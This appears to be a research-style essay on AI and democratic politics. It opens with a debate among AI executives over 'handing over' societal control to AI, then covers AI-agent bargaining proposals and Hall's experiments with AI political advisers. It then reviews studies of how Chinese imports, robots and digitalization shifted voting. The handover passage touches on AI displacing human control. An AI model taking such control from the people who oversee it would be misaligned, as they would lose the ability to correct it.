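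The argument from results, which Lechterman describes, starts from driverless cars. Once statistics show that they are safer, people should drive much less. By the same logic, once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February 2026 that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Amodei has also said that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

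Scott Alexander, quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo wonders how anyone could establish that, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

Executives at rival companies rejected the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would displace humans as the driving force in society. He said people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball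 Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Amodei wrote to Axios the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a ruler's efficiency never justified giving up self-determination. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of adopting slogans about human control while building much the same products. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

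Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that Amodei often argues for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

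Amodei's distinction is sound for drug design but harder to apply to who gets what. In a 2024 essay he speculated about a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using principles derived from human values. A system that decided everyone's income would be governing. Driverless cars also become a question of government once a city has to decide whether people may still drive themselves.

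Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies reject handing control to AI but have no better plan for superintelligence. The only alternative he knows of that is no worse is not to build it.

### Bargaining instead of governing

The bargaining argument rests on the work of the economist Ronald Coase and does not require a wise ruler. In 1960, Coase considered what happens when one person's activity harms another, as when a factory's smoke reaches the neighbors. The Coase theorem, as economists later named it, holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on whatever produces the largest total gain, no matter who holds the right initially.

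Suppose a data center would be worth 10 to a firm but would do 6 worth of harm to a town through noise, water use and spoiled views. If the town has the right to refuse, the firm can offer it any sum between 6 and 10 and both will gain. If the firm has the right to build, the town would pay up to 6 to stop it, but the firm would want at least 10, so they make no deal and the firm builds.

| Who holds the right | Payment to the town | Firm's gain | Town's gain | Total |
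|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 8 (anything from 6 to 10 would do) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Firm | 0 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

The firm builds whether or not the town has the right to refuse, and the total gain is 4 either way, but the town ends up ahead by 2 with that right and behind by 6 without it. A data center that cost the town 12 would not be built in either case. The firm would not pay a town with the right to refuse 12 for permission, and a town without that right would pay the firm between 10 and 12 to stay away.

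In practice, bargaining is expensive. If finding every affected resident, agreeing terms and drawing up contracts cost 5, more than the total gain of 4, the town's right to refuse would stop a project that could have left everyone better off. AI might remove these transaction costs, which are a standard reason for leaving such matters to planners and councils. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity* that learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance are precisely the tasks that AI agents could do at very low cost.

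Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes using AI agents to bargain over political disputes. In Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, everyone would have an agent that negotiates for them all day based on their preferences. If a child on a street has asthma, the family's agent would quote diesel trucks a higher price, and a truck's agent would either pay or take another route. Ambulances would pass for free. Ten thousand residents facing a polluting factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price.

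Krier anticipates that one homeowner might demand an absurd sum to let a development go ahead. His solution is for each homeowner to state privately the least they would accept, after which software makes the developer a single offer and pays every homeowner the same price. He says that exaggerating would not help, because it would risk the deal without raising the exaggerator's payment. But the homeowner with the highest minimum can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three homeowners would accept 1, 2 and 3. Since all of them receive the same price, each must get at least 3, for a total of 9. If the project is worth 10 to the developer, the third homeowner could ask for 3.3 and get it. A developer who valued the site at 8 would walk away, although the harm to the three owners adds up to only 6. Making negotiation easier does not fix this, because the problem is that people hide what they would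 really accept.

Agents also have to know what their owners want. Shahidi and colleagues point out that this is simple for house sellers, since most care about price and speed, but harder for a buyer, who weighs dozens of things, because small errors in describing them can add up. A resident deciding what compensation to accept for a data center next door is more like the buyer. The researchers add that cheap agents could congest markets and help firms obscure their prices, so it is uncertain whether people would gain overall.

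### Who starts with the right

Whether the town in the example gains 2 or loses 6 depends on who held the right at the start. Bargaining cannot settle who holds the right, because the parties bargain from that starting point. American towns that vote on data centers are partly voting on who holds it.

Krier accepts this. He calls the starting position "a normative, collective choice" and says agents can make that choice explicit and easier to renegotiate, but cannot make it for people. He would start from existing rights, built up over centuries of court decisions, and change them through democratic politics. He admits democratic institutions are slow and often captured by special interests, but he expects agents to improve them by learning citizens' views and deliberating on their behalf.

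He also concedes that people's starting positions can change what they agree to, as well as who ends up richer. A poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash now. Similarly, a poor town might accept 6 for a data center when a rich one would demand 12, so data centers would collect in poor towns even if every deal were voluntary. Krier proposes that governments or charities provide basic agents for people who cannot afford them, a program that legislators would have to fund.

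Krier's scheme would still leave other political decisions to make. Money would decide commercial matters such as delivery routes, while each person would have an equal say on community values such as a neighborhood's character, so somebody would have to rule on which disputes belong in which group. Courts would enforce the contracts, and the state would forbid some things at any price, including making dangerous pathogens. Krier mentions a problem raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that no court stands above the government to make it keep its own bargains. He suggests that public records of every deal would make cheating more embarrassing, but does not claim that they would prevent it.

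### Smarter politics

The political economist Andrew Hall wants to use AI to improve politics without replacing it. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he hopes for tools that help citizens and officials understand trade-offs and contest power, but warns that many political problems come from conflicts of values "that no amount of intelligence can undo". He compares AI to the printing press, which spread information, and suggests that AI might spread the ability to use it. He cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that Americans with more newspaper coverage of their representatives knew more about them and voted in a less partisan way, and that those representatives worked harder. An AI delegate could do more than a newspaper by following school board meetings, flagging decisions that affect its owner and claiming benefits the owner had missed.

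Hall's own experiments show that AI is still far from ready for this role. AI models in Japan steered left-wing voters toward the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read its website more easily than the main newspapers. An AI that advised shareholders how to vote changed its advice when he reworded the proposals slightly. When he asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done. This casts doubt on proposals to have millions of agents negotiate laws, though Hall thinks the problem can be solved and suggests testing such systems first where little is at stake.

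Hall finds the ownership of AI agents a harder problem. A citizen's agent runs on a company's model, which the company can change at any time, so it is unclear what the agent would do if the citizen asked it to file a complaint against that company. AI companies' published principles do not solve this, because each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can rewrite them at will. Hall suggests a constitutional convention at which companies, governments, researchers and civil society would negotiate binding limits. Companies would have to give up some of their power, and he admits that none of the current pressures on them (the threat of regulation, competition and public opinion) is yet strong enough on its own to make them do it.

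## How did competition from Chinese imports change voting?

Trade with China is the best-studied case of an economic change that probably made a country richer on average while putting many people out of work. Until 2000, American presidents renewed China's access to low tariffs every year, and Congress could refuse. The decisive change came in October 2000, when Congress made the access permanent. As Che, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, the law cut no tariffs but removed the risk that rates would jump from an average of 4% to an average of 34%, under a schedule dating from 1930. That risk had discouraged firms from investing in Chinese production for the American market. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010.

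### Job losses and how long they lasted

American manufacturing employment fell by 19% between October 2000 and March 2007. Chinese competition had eliminated 2.4 million American jobs by 2011, including 1 million in manufacturing, according to SciTechDaily's account of research by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. Textile and furniture makers lost many jobs, and the South Atlantic states and the Deep South were among the worst-hit regions.

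Few people moved away, and most of the lost jobs were not replaced for years. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that import competition lowered the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, 55% of the total fall. About 86% of that loss showed up as a lower overall employment rate. Cheaper goods offset some of the damage, but 6.3% of Americans still ended up with lower real incomes, according to *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

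The local damage is better established than the national totals. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the conservative think tank AEI, points out that this research mainly shows how some areas fared relative to others. Suppose an exposed town loses 5 jobs per 100 workers, while a town with no competing industry gains 1 because its firms can buy cheaper parts. The difference is 6, and applying that figure to the whole country would overstate the loss. Bertrand (2021), in a published comment on the persistence study, questioned how much of the national decline in manufacturing the China shock explains. She did not dispute that the shock may have left some communities "economically battered for the longer run".

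Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, followed individual workers as well as places. After 2010, the number of jobs in places exposed to Chinese imports rose past its old level, although manufacturing kept shrinking and the share of residents with jobs stayed low. Young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there accounted for almost all of the recovery. Few former factory workers moved into other industries, and most stayed where they were and never fully regained their earnings. Workers in import-competing industries in Finland, Germany and Britain also had lower earnings growth than comparable workers in other industries, according to the paper.

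This turnover makes the election studies harder to interpret, because a place's vote can change when its residents change their minds or when different people live there. By 2016, some voters in exposed towns had been children when the factories closed.

### Television and campaign money

Autor and colleagues tested whether exposed places also changed politically between 2000 and 2016. In most tests, they measured exposure as the rise in Chinese import penetration from 2002 to 2010, which averaged 0.71 percentage points. They used Chinese imports by other rich countries as the instrument. They report most results as the gap between a more exposed district, at the 75th percentile of exposure, and a less exposed one, at the 25th. The two differ by 0.49 percentage points, so an estimated effect of 10 per point of exposure becomes a gap of 4.9.

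The first test used Nielsen ratings, which measure what households watch. Between the elections of 2004 and 2012, Fox News, which openly supports Republicans, gained 5.2 percentage points more of the cable news audience in areas more exposed to Chinese imports than in less exposed ones. About three fifths of this gain came from MSNBC's share and the rest from CNN's, and both channels have mostly Democratic viewers. The total audience for cable news grew nationally over these years, but exposure had no clear effect on it. Four fifths of the long-run effect on Fox's share had appeared by 2008, well before Donald Trump ran for president.

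Campaign donations changed differently. The researchers sorted donors into a left-leaning, a middle and a right-leaning group, each of which had given a third of the money in 2002. By 2010, donations from the left-leaning group had grown about 35% more in more exposed districts than in less exposed ones, and donations from the right-leaning group about 23% more. The gap for the middle group was about 12%, which could have been chance. By 2016, the gap for left-leaning donors had widened to 55%. The gap for right-leaning donors was about 26%, but by then it too could have been chance.

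Autor and colleagues call the change in donations polarized and the change in television viewing rightward. Suppose that of 100 voters, 30 are on the left, 40 in the center and 30 on the right. If 5 people leave the center for each side, the result is 35, 30 and 35. This shift is polarized because the center has shrunk but the average position has not moved. If instead 10 people move from left to center and 10 from center to right, the result is 20, 40 and 40. The center is the same size, but the electorate as a whole has moved right. Donations grew at both ends. The extra Fox viewers lived mostly in White households, and no other group moved toward the left-leaning channels to balance them. The researchers say they have no preferred explanation for why the two measures differ.

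### Who won seats in Congress

Between 2002 and 2010, districts more exposed to competition from Chinese imports became 11.8 percentage points more likely than less exposed ones to elect a Republican to the House of Representatives. The gap first appeared in the 2010 midterm elections, when many members of the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, won seats in Congress. It lasted through 2016.

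Yet the estimated effect on the Republican share of the vote is slightly below zero. A party can win more seats with fewer votes. If it gains 3 points in a district where it had 48% and loses 5 in a district where it had 70%, its average share falls but it wins an extra seat. The estimates fit this pattern, because Republicans did better in 179 competitive districts and worse in districts one party held safely, though none of these estimates is precise. Turnout among registered voters, which averaged 46.7% in 2002, also rose 2.6 points more in districts that were more exposed.

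The researchers counted politicians as moderate if they would have been in the more centrist half of their party's House members in 2002. The table compares how the chance of electing each type changed from 2002 to 2010 in more and less exposed districts. Each figure is the difference between the two changes, in percentage points. One column measures politicians' positions by their donors, and the other by their votes in Congress.

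| Type of winner | Placed by donors | Placed by votes in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | −4.1 | +1.0 |
| Moderate Democrat | −7.7 | −11.6 |
| Moderate Republican | −2.9 | −5.9 |
| Conservative Republican | +14.6 | +17.5 |

Conservative Republicans gained on both measures, and moderate Democrats lost the most. By 2016, moderate Democrats' losses equaled 86% of conservative Republicans' gains.

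Competition from Chinese imports affected voting differently depending on a county's racial makeup. Between 2004 and 2015, the share of non-Hispanic White Americans with conservative views rose from 22% to 35%, according to Pew surveys, while the share of other Americans with liberal views rose from 37% to 44%. Autor and colleagues therefore separated counties where non-Hispanic Whites made up most of the voting-age population in 2000 from the rest. In the majority-White counties, greater exposure to Chinese imports helped conservative Republicans. In the other counties, more exposed places became 21.5 percentage points more likely by 2016 to elect a liberal Democrat and 21.1 points less likely to elect a moderate one.

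Those last two estimates are among the most precise in the study, but they come from a small part of the country, since the majority-White group corresponds to 370 of the 432 districts. Republicans came out ahead partly because of this difference in numbers and partly because conservative Republicans took seats from moderate Democrats, while liberal Democrats mostly replaced other Democrats.

### Presidential votes

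Presidential elections are easier to compare, because every county chooses between the same candidates. Autor and colleagues used the 2000, 2008 and 2016 elections, when a president was leaving office after two terms. Between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose about 0.9 points more in more exposed counties than in less exposed ones. Between 2000 and 2016, it rose about 1.0 point more. In a county that casts 50,000 votes, one point means 500 votes going to the Republican instead of the Democrat, which changes the margin by 1,000.

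Shifts of this size matter in close elections. Trump won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016 by less than a point each. In a related research note, Autor and colleagues calculated that if the trade shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won all three states and the presidency. Their calculation treats a difference between counties as a nationwide effect. They call the scenario restrictive because it ignores the possibility that representatives elected earlier as a result of the shock also influenced the 2016 election.

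### Strong evidence that is not definitive

In a 2016 draft, Autor and colleagues reported "strong evidence" that exposed districts had removed moderates from office. In the 2020 article, they call the evidence of realignment "strong though not definitive". The caution is appropriate because the estimates are imprecise. The estimate for Republican victories is only about twice its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate could vary by chance, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 23 points. The donor-based estimates for conservative Republicans fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

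The researchers also warn that splitting the data by race raises the risk of false positives, and they wanted more years of results to learn whether the shifts would last. They do not present the trade shock as the origin of American polarization, since the gap between the parties in Congress has been widening since the late 1970s. They rule out the explanation that exposed places only followed a national drift to the right, because liberal Democrats and left-leaning donors also gained ground in those places.

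### Western Europe and Brexit

In Western Europe, China's share of manufacturing imports rose from about 1% in 1988 to about 7% in 2007. Colantone and Stanig compared regional exposure to this rise with the results of 76 parliamentary elections. Voters in more exposed districts moved to the right and toward nationalist positions, and radical-right parties won a larger share of the vote there. Colantone and Stanig call the effect on the radical-right vote "non-negligible". Their data end in 2007, before the financial crisis and the arrival of more than a million refugees in 2015, so neither event can account for the result.

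The study also used the European Social Survey, which asks individuals how they voted. Living in a region exposed to Chinese imports made people more likely to support a radical-right party. The effect was about as large among service and public-sector workers, whose jobs Chinese factories did not threaten, as among other voters. People seem to have reacted to the condition of their region as well as to their own losses.

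Colantone and Stanig trace the turn to the right to the weakening of a bargain made after the Second World War, in which voters in Western countries accepted open trade and the state insured them against its risks. As companies became freer to move abroad, governments found it harder to tax them, and the promise of help became less believable. Voters who had once looked to the left for compensation then looked elsewhere for protection. Radical-right parties offered them what the researchers call economic nationalism, which combines trade barriers and appeals to the nation with lower taxes and a smaller welfare state at home. The most protectionist platform in their data came from Italy's Northern League in 2008.

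According to Autor and colleagues, *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) found that British regions more exposed to trade with China voted more strongly to leave the European Union. Because Britain had held only one earlier referendum on membership, in 1975, studies of the 2016 result have to compare regions with one another and cannot follow how each region's vote changed from one election to the next. This makes it harder to separate the effect of trade from long-standing regional attitudes. Autor and colleagues also cite work showing that the far right gained more in French and German regions that faced more competition from low-wage countries.

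### Exposed counties that turned to the Democrats

Che and colleagues found what looks like the opposite for the United States. They measured each county's exposure by the tariff increases that the 2000 law ruled out, weighted by each industry's share of the county's jobs. Exposure averaged 6.1 percentage points. They then compared how voting changed between the 1990s and the years after 2000 in more and less exposed counties.

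In a more exposed county, the Democratic share of the House vote between 2002 and 2008 was 2.2 percentage points higher than it would have been in a less exposed one, again comparing the upper and lower quarters. Democrats had won 49% of the vote in the average county in 2000. The effect in Senate races was about 1.5 points and less certain, and Che and colleagues found no effect in presidential races. More and less exposed counties did not differ during the 1990s, which suggests that their voting had not already been diverging.

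The researchers think voters had a practical reason for choosing Democrats. To test this, they compared how House members voted on trade bills after very close elections. A Democrat and a Republican who each barely won probably represent similar districts, so any difference in their votes should come from their party. In the 1990s, when Democratic president Bill Clinton supported trade agreements, the two parties voted much alike. Among members elected from 2002 to 2010, the share of votes cast in favor of trade was about 30 percentage points lower for Democrats than for Republicans. The parties had moved apart quickly after Republican George W. Bush became president. The pro-trade share of Democrats' votes fell from 69% in the Congress elected in 1998 to 40% in the next one, while the Republican share rose from 70% to 80%.

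The Democratic advantage began to shrink after 2008 and had disappeared by 2016. Tea Party Republicans were more hostile to trade agreements than most Americans. Exposed districts had slightly more Tea Party activists, and their residents viewed the movement slightly more favorably, but exposure did not make Tea Party candidates more likely to win. Republicans and Democrats elected in 2012 and 2014 again voted similarly on trade, although Congress considered few trade bills in those years.

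### Why the American studies differ

The main difference is that Autor and colleagues measure changes in House races from 2002, whereas Che and colleagues compare the 2000s with the 1990s. About two thirds of the steep fall in manufacturing employment between 2000 and the recession that began in late 2007 happened between the 2000 and 2002 elections. A study that starts in 2002 therefore misses any shift toward the Democrats caused by earlier layoffs. Voters were already reacting by then. In 2002 Tom Sawyer, an Ohio Democrat who had supported trade agreements, lost his party's primary, and news reports attributed his defeat to his record on trade.

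| | Autor and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for House races | 2002 | The 1990s |
| Measure of exposure | Growth in Chinese imports | Tariff increase ruled out in 2000 |
| House vote | Little change in party shares | Democrats up 2.2 points in 2002–2008, then fading |
| House seats | Republicans gain from 2010 | No extra wins for Tea Party candidates |
| Presidential vote | Republicans gain about 1 point, 2000 to 2016 | No effect, 1992 to 2008 |

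The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest. Autor and colleagues also found that Republicans lost votes, on average, in safe seats, and Che and colleagues found some evidence that Democrats gained votes mostly in districts they already held. Extra votes in those districts would not have changed who sat in Congress. When Che and colleagues applied both measures of exposure to the same years and the same kind of area, the results for the House vote were similar, so most of the disagreement comes from the studies covering different years.

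The presidential results are harder to reconcile. Che and colleagues pooled every presidential election from 1992 to 2008, including those with a sitting president on the ballot, while Autor and colleagues left such elections out because voters tend to favor the president's party. The turnout results also come from different elections, since Che and colleagues had turnout figures only for presidential years. An earlier version of their paper, *Does Trade Liberalization with China Influence U.S. Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2016), reported higher turnout in exposed counties, but the later draft found no effect.

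Both sets of results depend on how the researchers adjust for other differences between places. The Democratic gain in the study by Che and colleagues disappears without adjustments for characteristics such as income, education and age. Their estimate of the gain is 2.2 points for counties but 7.0 for congressional districts. Autor and colleagues' estimate for Republican seats becomes precise only after they adjust for region. Voting did change in exposed places, but the size of the change is much less certain.

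### An efficient change that did not stay out of politics

Hanson, discussing *On the Persistence of the China Shock* with the Brookings Institution, said that nothing in it challenges "the idea that free trade raises gross domestic product". Trade with China became a political issue even though, on that view, it made the country richer and the gains could have covered the losses. By 2016, both main presidential candidates opposed new trade agreements, and Trump was calling for a 45% tariff on Chinese goods.

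Che and colleagues cite research by Bombardini, Li and Trebbi, who found that members of Congress had extensive information about the coming shock from Chinese imports but gave little weight to its negative effects. More knowledge alone would not have led them to deal with the harm, because they also had to care about the people who would lose.

The tariffs that followed harmed other people. Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024) mapped which counties Trump's 2018 tariffs protected, which suffered from foreign retaliation and which received farm subsidies, to see how each affected that year's House elections. According to Che and colleagues, an earlier draft of that study found that Republicans lost support in areas exposed to the trade war.

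This evidence only partly supports the forecast that economic change will sharply intensify political conflict. The measured effects on votes are mostly one or two percentage points, and Republicans' gains in seats took about a decade to appear. In the 2000s, voters exposed to import competition turned to an established party that was already promising what they wanted, which looks like ordinary democratic politics. The later move toward conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats fits the forecast better.

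The largest political effect may have been that both national parties turned against trade agreements. That change reached voters in every county, so comparisons between places don't measure it.

Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had such a visible effect because it harmed particular towns, and especially men with less education. They note that new technology had affected professionals in wealthy cities as well as factory workers. If voters reacted because the losses were concentrated, an equally efficient change that harmed just as many people but spread the losses more evenly could cause less electoral upheaval.

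## How did robots and earlier machines change voting?

Industrial robots spread through factories in rich countries during the same years that imports from China were growing. The International Federation of Robotics, whose counts most researchers use, defines an industrial robot as an automatic machine that can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding, assembly or packing. This definition excludes textile looms and software. By 2015 the United States had about 1.7 robots for every thousand workers.

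*The Robots are Coming for Our Jobs* (Prieto and Titelman, 2024) cites a 2020 estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In a town with 1,000 workers and a 60% employment rate, that means about three jobs lost for each robot. In earlier drafts, Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest losses among men, factory workers and people without a college degree.

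Robots had different effects elsewhere. In Germany, according to research that Gallego and Kurer review, new service jobs replaced all the factory jobs that robots eliminated. Existing factory workers kept their jobs at lower wages, but young people could no longer get hired. In France and Spain, firms that bought robots took on more workers, but competitors without robots cut more jobs than those firms added. Robots therefore harmed many people who had never worked with one.

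### Measuring one person's exposure

Asking voters what they do for a living and looking up how easily a machine could do that job misses many of the people who lost out to robots, according to Anelli, Colantone and Stanig's *We Were the Robots* (2019). The paper gives the example of a factory worker who loses a secure job to a robot and becomes a janitor in a fast-food restaurant. The worker's current job looks safe from automation, although a robot has already taken the previous one. An unemployed worker has no current job to look up.

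The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots became common:

**Exposure of a person = national growth in robots × sum over occupations of (chance of working in that occupation × how easily machines can do it)**

The researchers used labor surveys from the early 1990s to estimate a person's chance of working in each occupation, based on age, gender, education and region. They also gave each occupation a score, usually an earlier estimate of the probability that computers could take it over. They measured the growth in robots over the two years before an election and used the growth of robots in other countries as an instrumental variable.

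Suppose that in the early 1990s a man with little schooling had a 60% chance of working on an assembly line, which scores 0.9, and a 40% chance of working as a cleaner, which scores 0.5. His vulnerability is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.74. A woman in the same region with a degree had an 80% chance of teaching, which scores 0.1, and a 20% chance of office work, which scores 0.9, so her vulnerability is 0.26. If the country's stock of robots then grows by 10%, his exposure is 0.74 × 0.10 = 0.074 and hers is 0.026.

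A regional study treats everyone in a region as equally exposed to robots. It can also miss changes in how individuals vote. If robots lead 50 voters in a region to switch to a radical-right party and 50 others to leave it, the party's total stays the same even though 100 people changed their votes. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that economic distress and political dissatisfaction were hard to see when comparing regions but clear when comparing individuals.

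### The radical right gained and the left did not

The 2021 study covers voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, when average support for these parties was only about 5%. The gap between the most and least exposed people also varied by place. It was a little over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and as much as 6.5 points in the North region of France in 2002.

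The result held after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization. These adjustments may remove part of the real effect, because losing a secure job could itself make people more nationalist or more anxious about their status.

One weakness of the method is that, in any one election, the growth in robots is the same for everyone in a country, so voters' exposure differs only by their age, gender, education and region. Men with little schooling may favor the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. To address this, Anelli and colleagues compared people in the same occupational class with similar values in the 2019 paper, and the estimated effect fell by about a quarter. It fell by about half when they replaced the expert scores with workers' own opinions about whether technology destroys jobs, so the direction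 of the effect is better established than its size.

The same paper includes a regional comparison that does not rely on voters' education, covering 83 elections in 14 countries from the early 1990s to 2016. Raising a region's exposure to robots by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, increased the radical-right vote by 1.8 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.4 points. The average radical-right vote was 5.7%. Because most robots are in car plants, the researchers also repeated the individual comparison without car workers, and the result barely changed.

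The votes moved toward right-wing parties that opposed free trade and European integration, even though workers at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution, which might have been expected to help the left. Pro-trade left-wing parties and free-market right-wing parties lost support, and the gains of protectionist left-wing parties were not statistically significant. Anelli and colleagues think voters doubted promises of compensation, as Colantone and Stanig argued about trade. Anelli and colleagues also say that robots weakened the trade unions that had linked factory workers to the left.

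In the comparison of individuals, people with higher exposure were also less satisfied with their government and with the way democracy worked, and felt less able to influence politics. They were less likely to have a permanent contract and more likely to expect to lose their job. These findings are a warning that people who lose out from automation may not accept defeat at the polls, because they may have given up on democracy and not just on a party.

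### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) concluded that the spread of robots may have decided the 2016 presidential election in Donald Trump's favor, although he hardly mentioned technology in his campaign. The paper compared how many robots each American county's industries had added between 2011 and 2015 with how the county's vote had changed since 2012. The Republican share of the two-party vote rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average county. In a simple comparison, it rose 1.3 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th.

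Counties with more robots also had less educated residents, higher unemployment and more rural voters. The gap shrank to about 0.4 points when Frey and colleagues adjusted for such differences, including exposure to Chinese imports, and compared counties only within the same state. Their preferred estimate, 0.9 points, uses each area's mix of industries in 1980 instead of 2011, because recent local events cannot have influenced the earlier mix.

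This instrument solves only part of the problem. It still uses American robot purchases, and places that built cars in 1980 may have turned to Trump for reasons unrelated to robots, such as his promises on trade. The researchers also tried an instrument based on robot purchases in ten European countries, which would have dealt with some of these concerns. But with all the adjustments in place, it predicted American exposure too poorly to give a useful estimate. The estimate was five times as large as the preferred one, and its standard error was almost as big as the estimate itself.

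Frey and colleagues used the preferred estimate to simulate the election with slower growth in robot exposure. Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if the growth had been 10% lower, and Wisconsin if it had been 75% lower. To win the election she also needed Pennsylvania, which would have required 95% lower growth, or almost no new robots. The last column of the table repeats the 95% scenario with the smaller estimate, which produced the 0.4-point gap. Positive figures are Trump's lead in percentage points, and negative ones are Clinton's.

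| | Actual result | 95% less growth, preferred estimate | 95% less growth, smaller estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.4 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.3 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.4 |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 260 | 290 |

With the smaller estimate, only Michigan flips to Clinton, and Trump still becomes president. With the preferred estimate, Clinton's victory depends on winning Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a point, or roughly 600 votes. If that estimate had been 2% lower, Trump would have kept the state and the presidency, and its margin of error is more than 50% in either direction.

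The exercise also assumes that nothing else would have changed without new robots. American factories that did not automate might have lost business to foreign ones that did, as French firms without robots lost ground to rivals that had them. Workers in the same towns could then have lost their jobs anyway.

Frey and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the exercise. Counties that added more robots moved further toward Trump in every version of their comparison, but the evidence that robots decided the election is much weaker. Autor and colleagues similarly found that Chinese imports could have tipped the same three states. Both could be right, because the election was so close that many different causes could each have tipped it.

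### The workers who gained

Most studies of technology and voting focus on people who lost out. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll studied the whole British workforce between 1997 and 2017. They measured how much each industry invested in computers, software and communications equipment, which have reached far more workplaces than robots. Their survey data followed the same people over time, so they could compare each worker's politics before and after the investment. This rules out the possibility that people with certain views had chosen certain industries.

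Investment in digital technology raised wages for most workers without substantially raising unemployment. Workers with middle or high levels of education benefited, and as their industries digitalized, they became more likely to vote, to support the Conservative Party and to support whichever party was in government. Gallego and Kurer add that the shift toward the governing party was strongest when the center-right held power.

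Gallego and colleagues also found some evidence that unskilled workers in digitalizing industries moved toward right-wing populists. The same technology pushed people in different political directions, and the researchers think this probably adds to polarization. It could do so even if the winners outnumber the losers and most voters are content.

The British study covers only people who stayed in the labor market, so it leaves out some of those worst affected. In the United States, according to a study that Gallego and Kurer cite, six out of ten workers displaced by robots left the labor force. Some of these people may stop voting. In Germany, Britain and Switzerland, workers in routine jobs who felt threatened but kept their jobs were especially likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended not to vote. If turnout rises among people who benefit from technology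 and falls among the unemployed, election results will understate how many people technology has harmed.

Technology can also change who lives and works in a place. In German regions that adopted more robots or computers, growth in service and professional jobs more than made up for the decline in routine ones. People in these growing occupations tend to have progressive views, so Gallego and Kurer think the net effect there may favor newer left-wing parties such as the Greens more than anti-establishment parties. In the United States, successful technology entrepreneurs are conservative on regulation but very progressive on social questions, and they support the Democrats without much enthusiasm.

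### Smashing machines and voting against railroads

In 1830, English farm workers rioted and destroyed threshing machines, which separated grain from straw, work that had employed many of them. Frey and colleagues cite a study by Caprettini and Voth, which found that riots were about 50% more likely in places that had adopted the machines.

Most of these workers could not vote, because the law required voters to own property. They could petition Parliament or break machines. Textile workers known as Luddites had already smashed machinery in 1811–13, but they failed to stop its spread. Britain sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808.

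Workers did eventually share in the gains. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker grew by 46% while real wages rose by only 14%, although economic historians still dispute the wage figures. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker. Optimists about AI can fairly cite this history as a case in which machines eventually made almost everyone richer. But the period of slow wage growth lasted sixty years, longer than most working lives, so many people who lost their trades never benefited.

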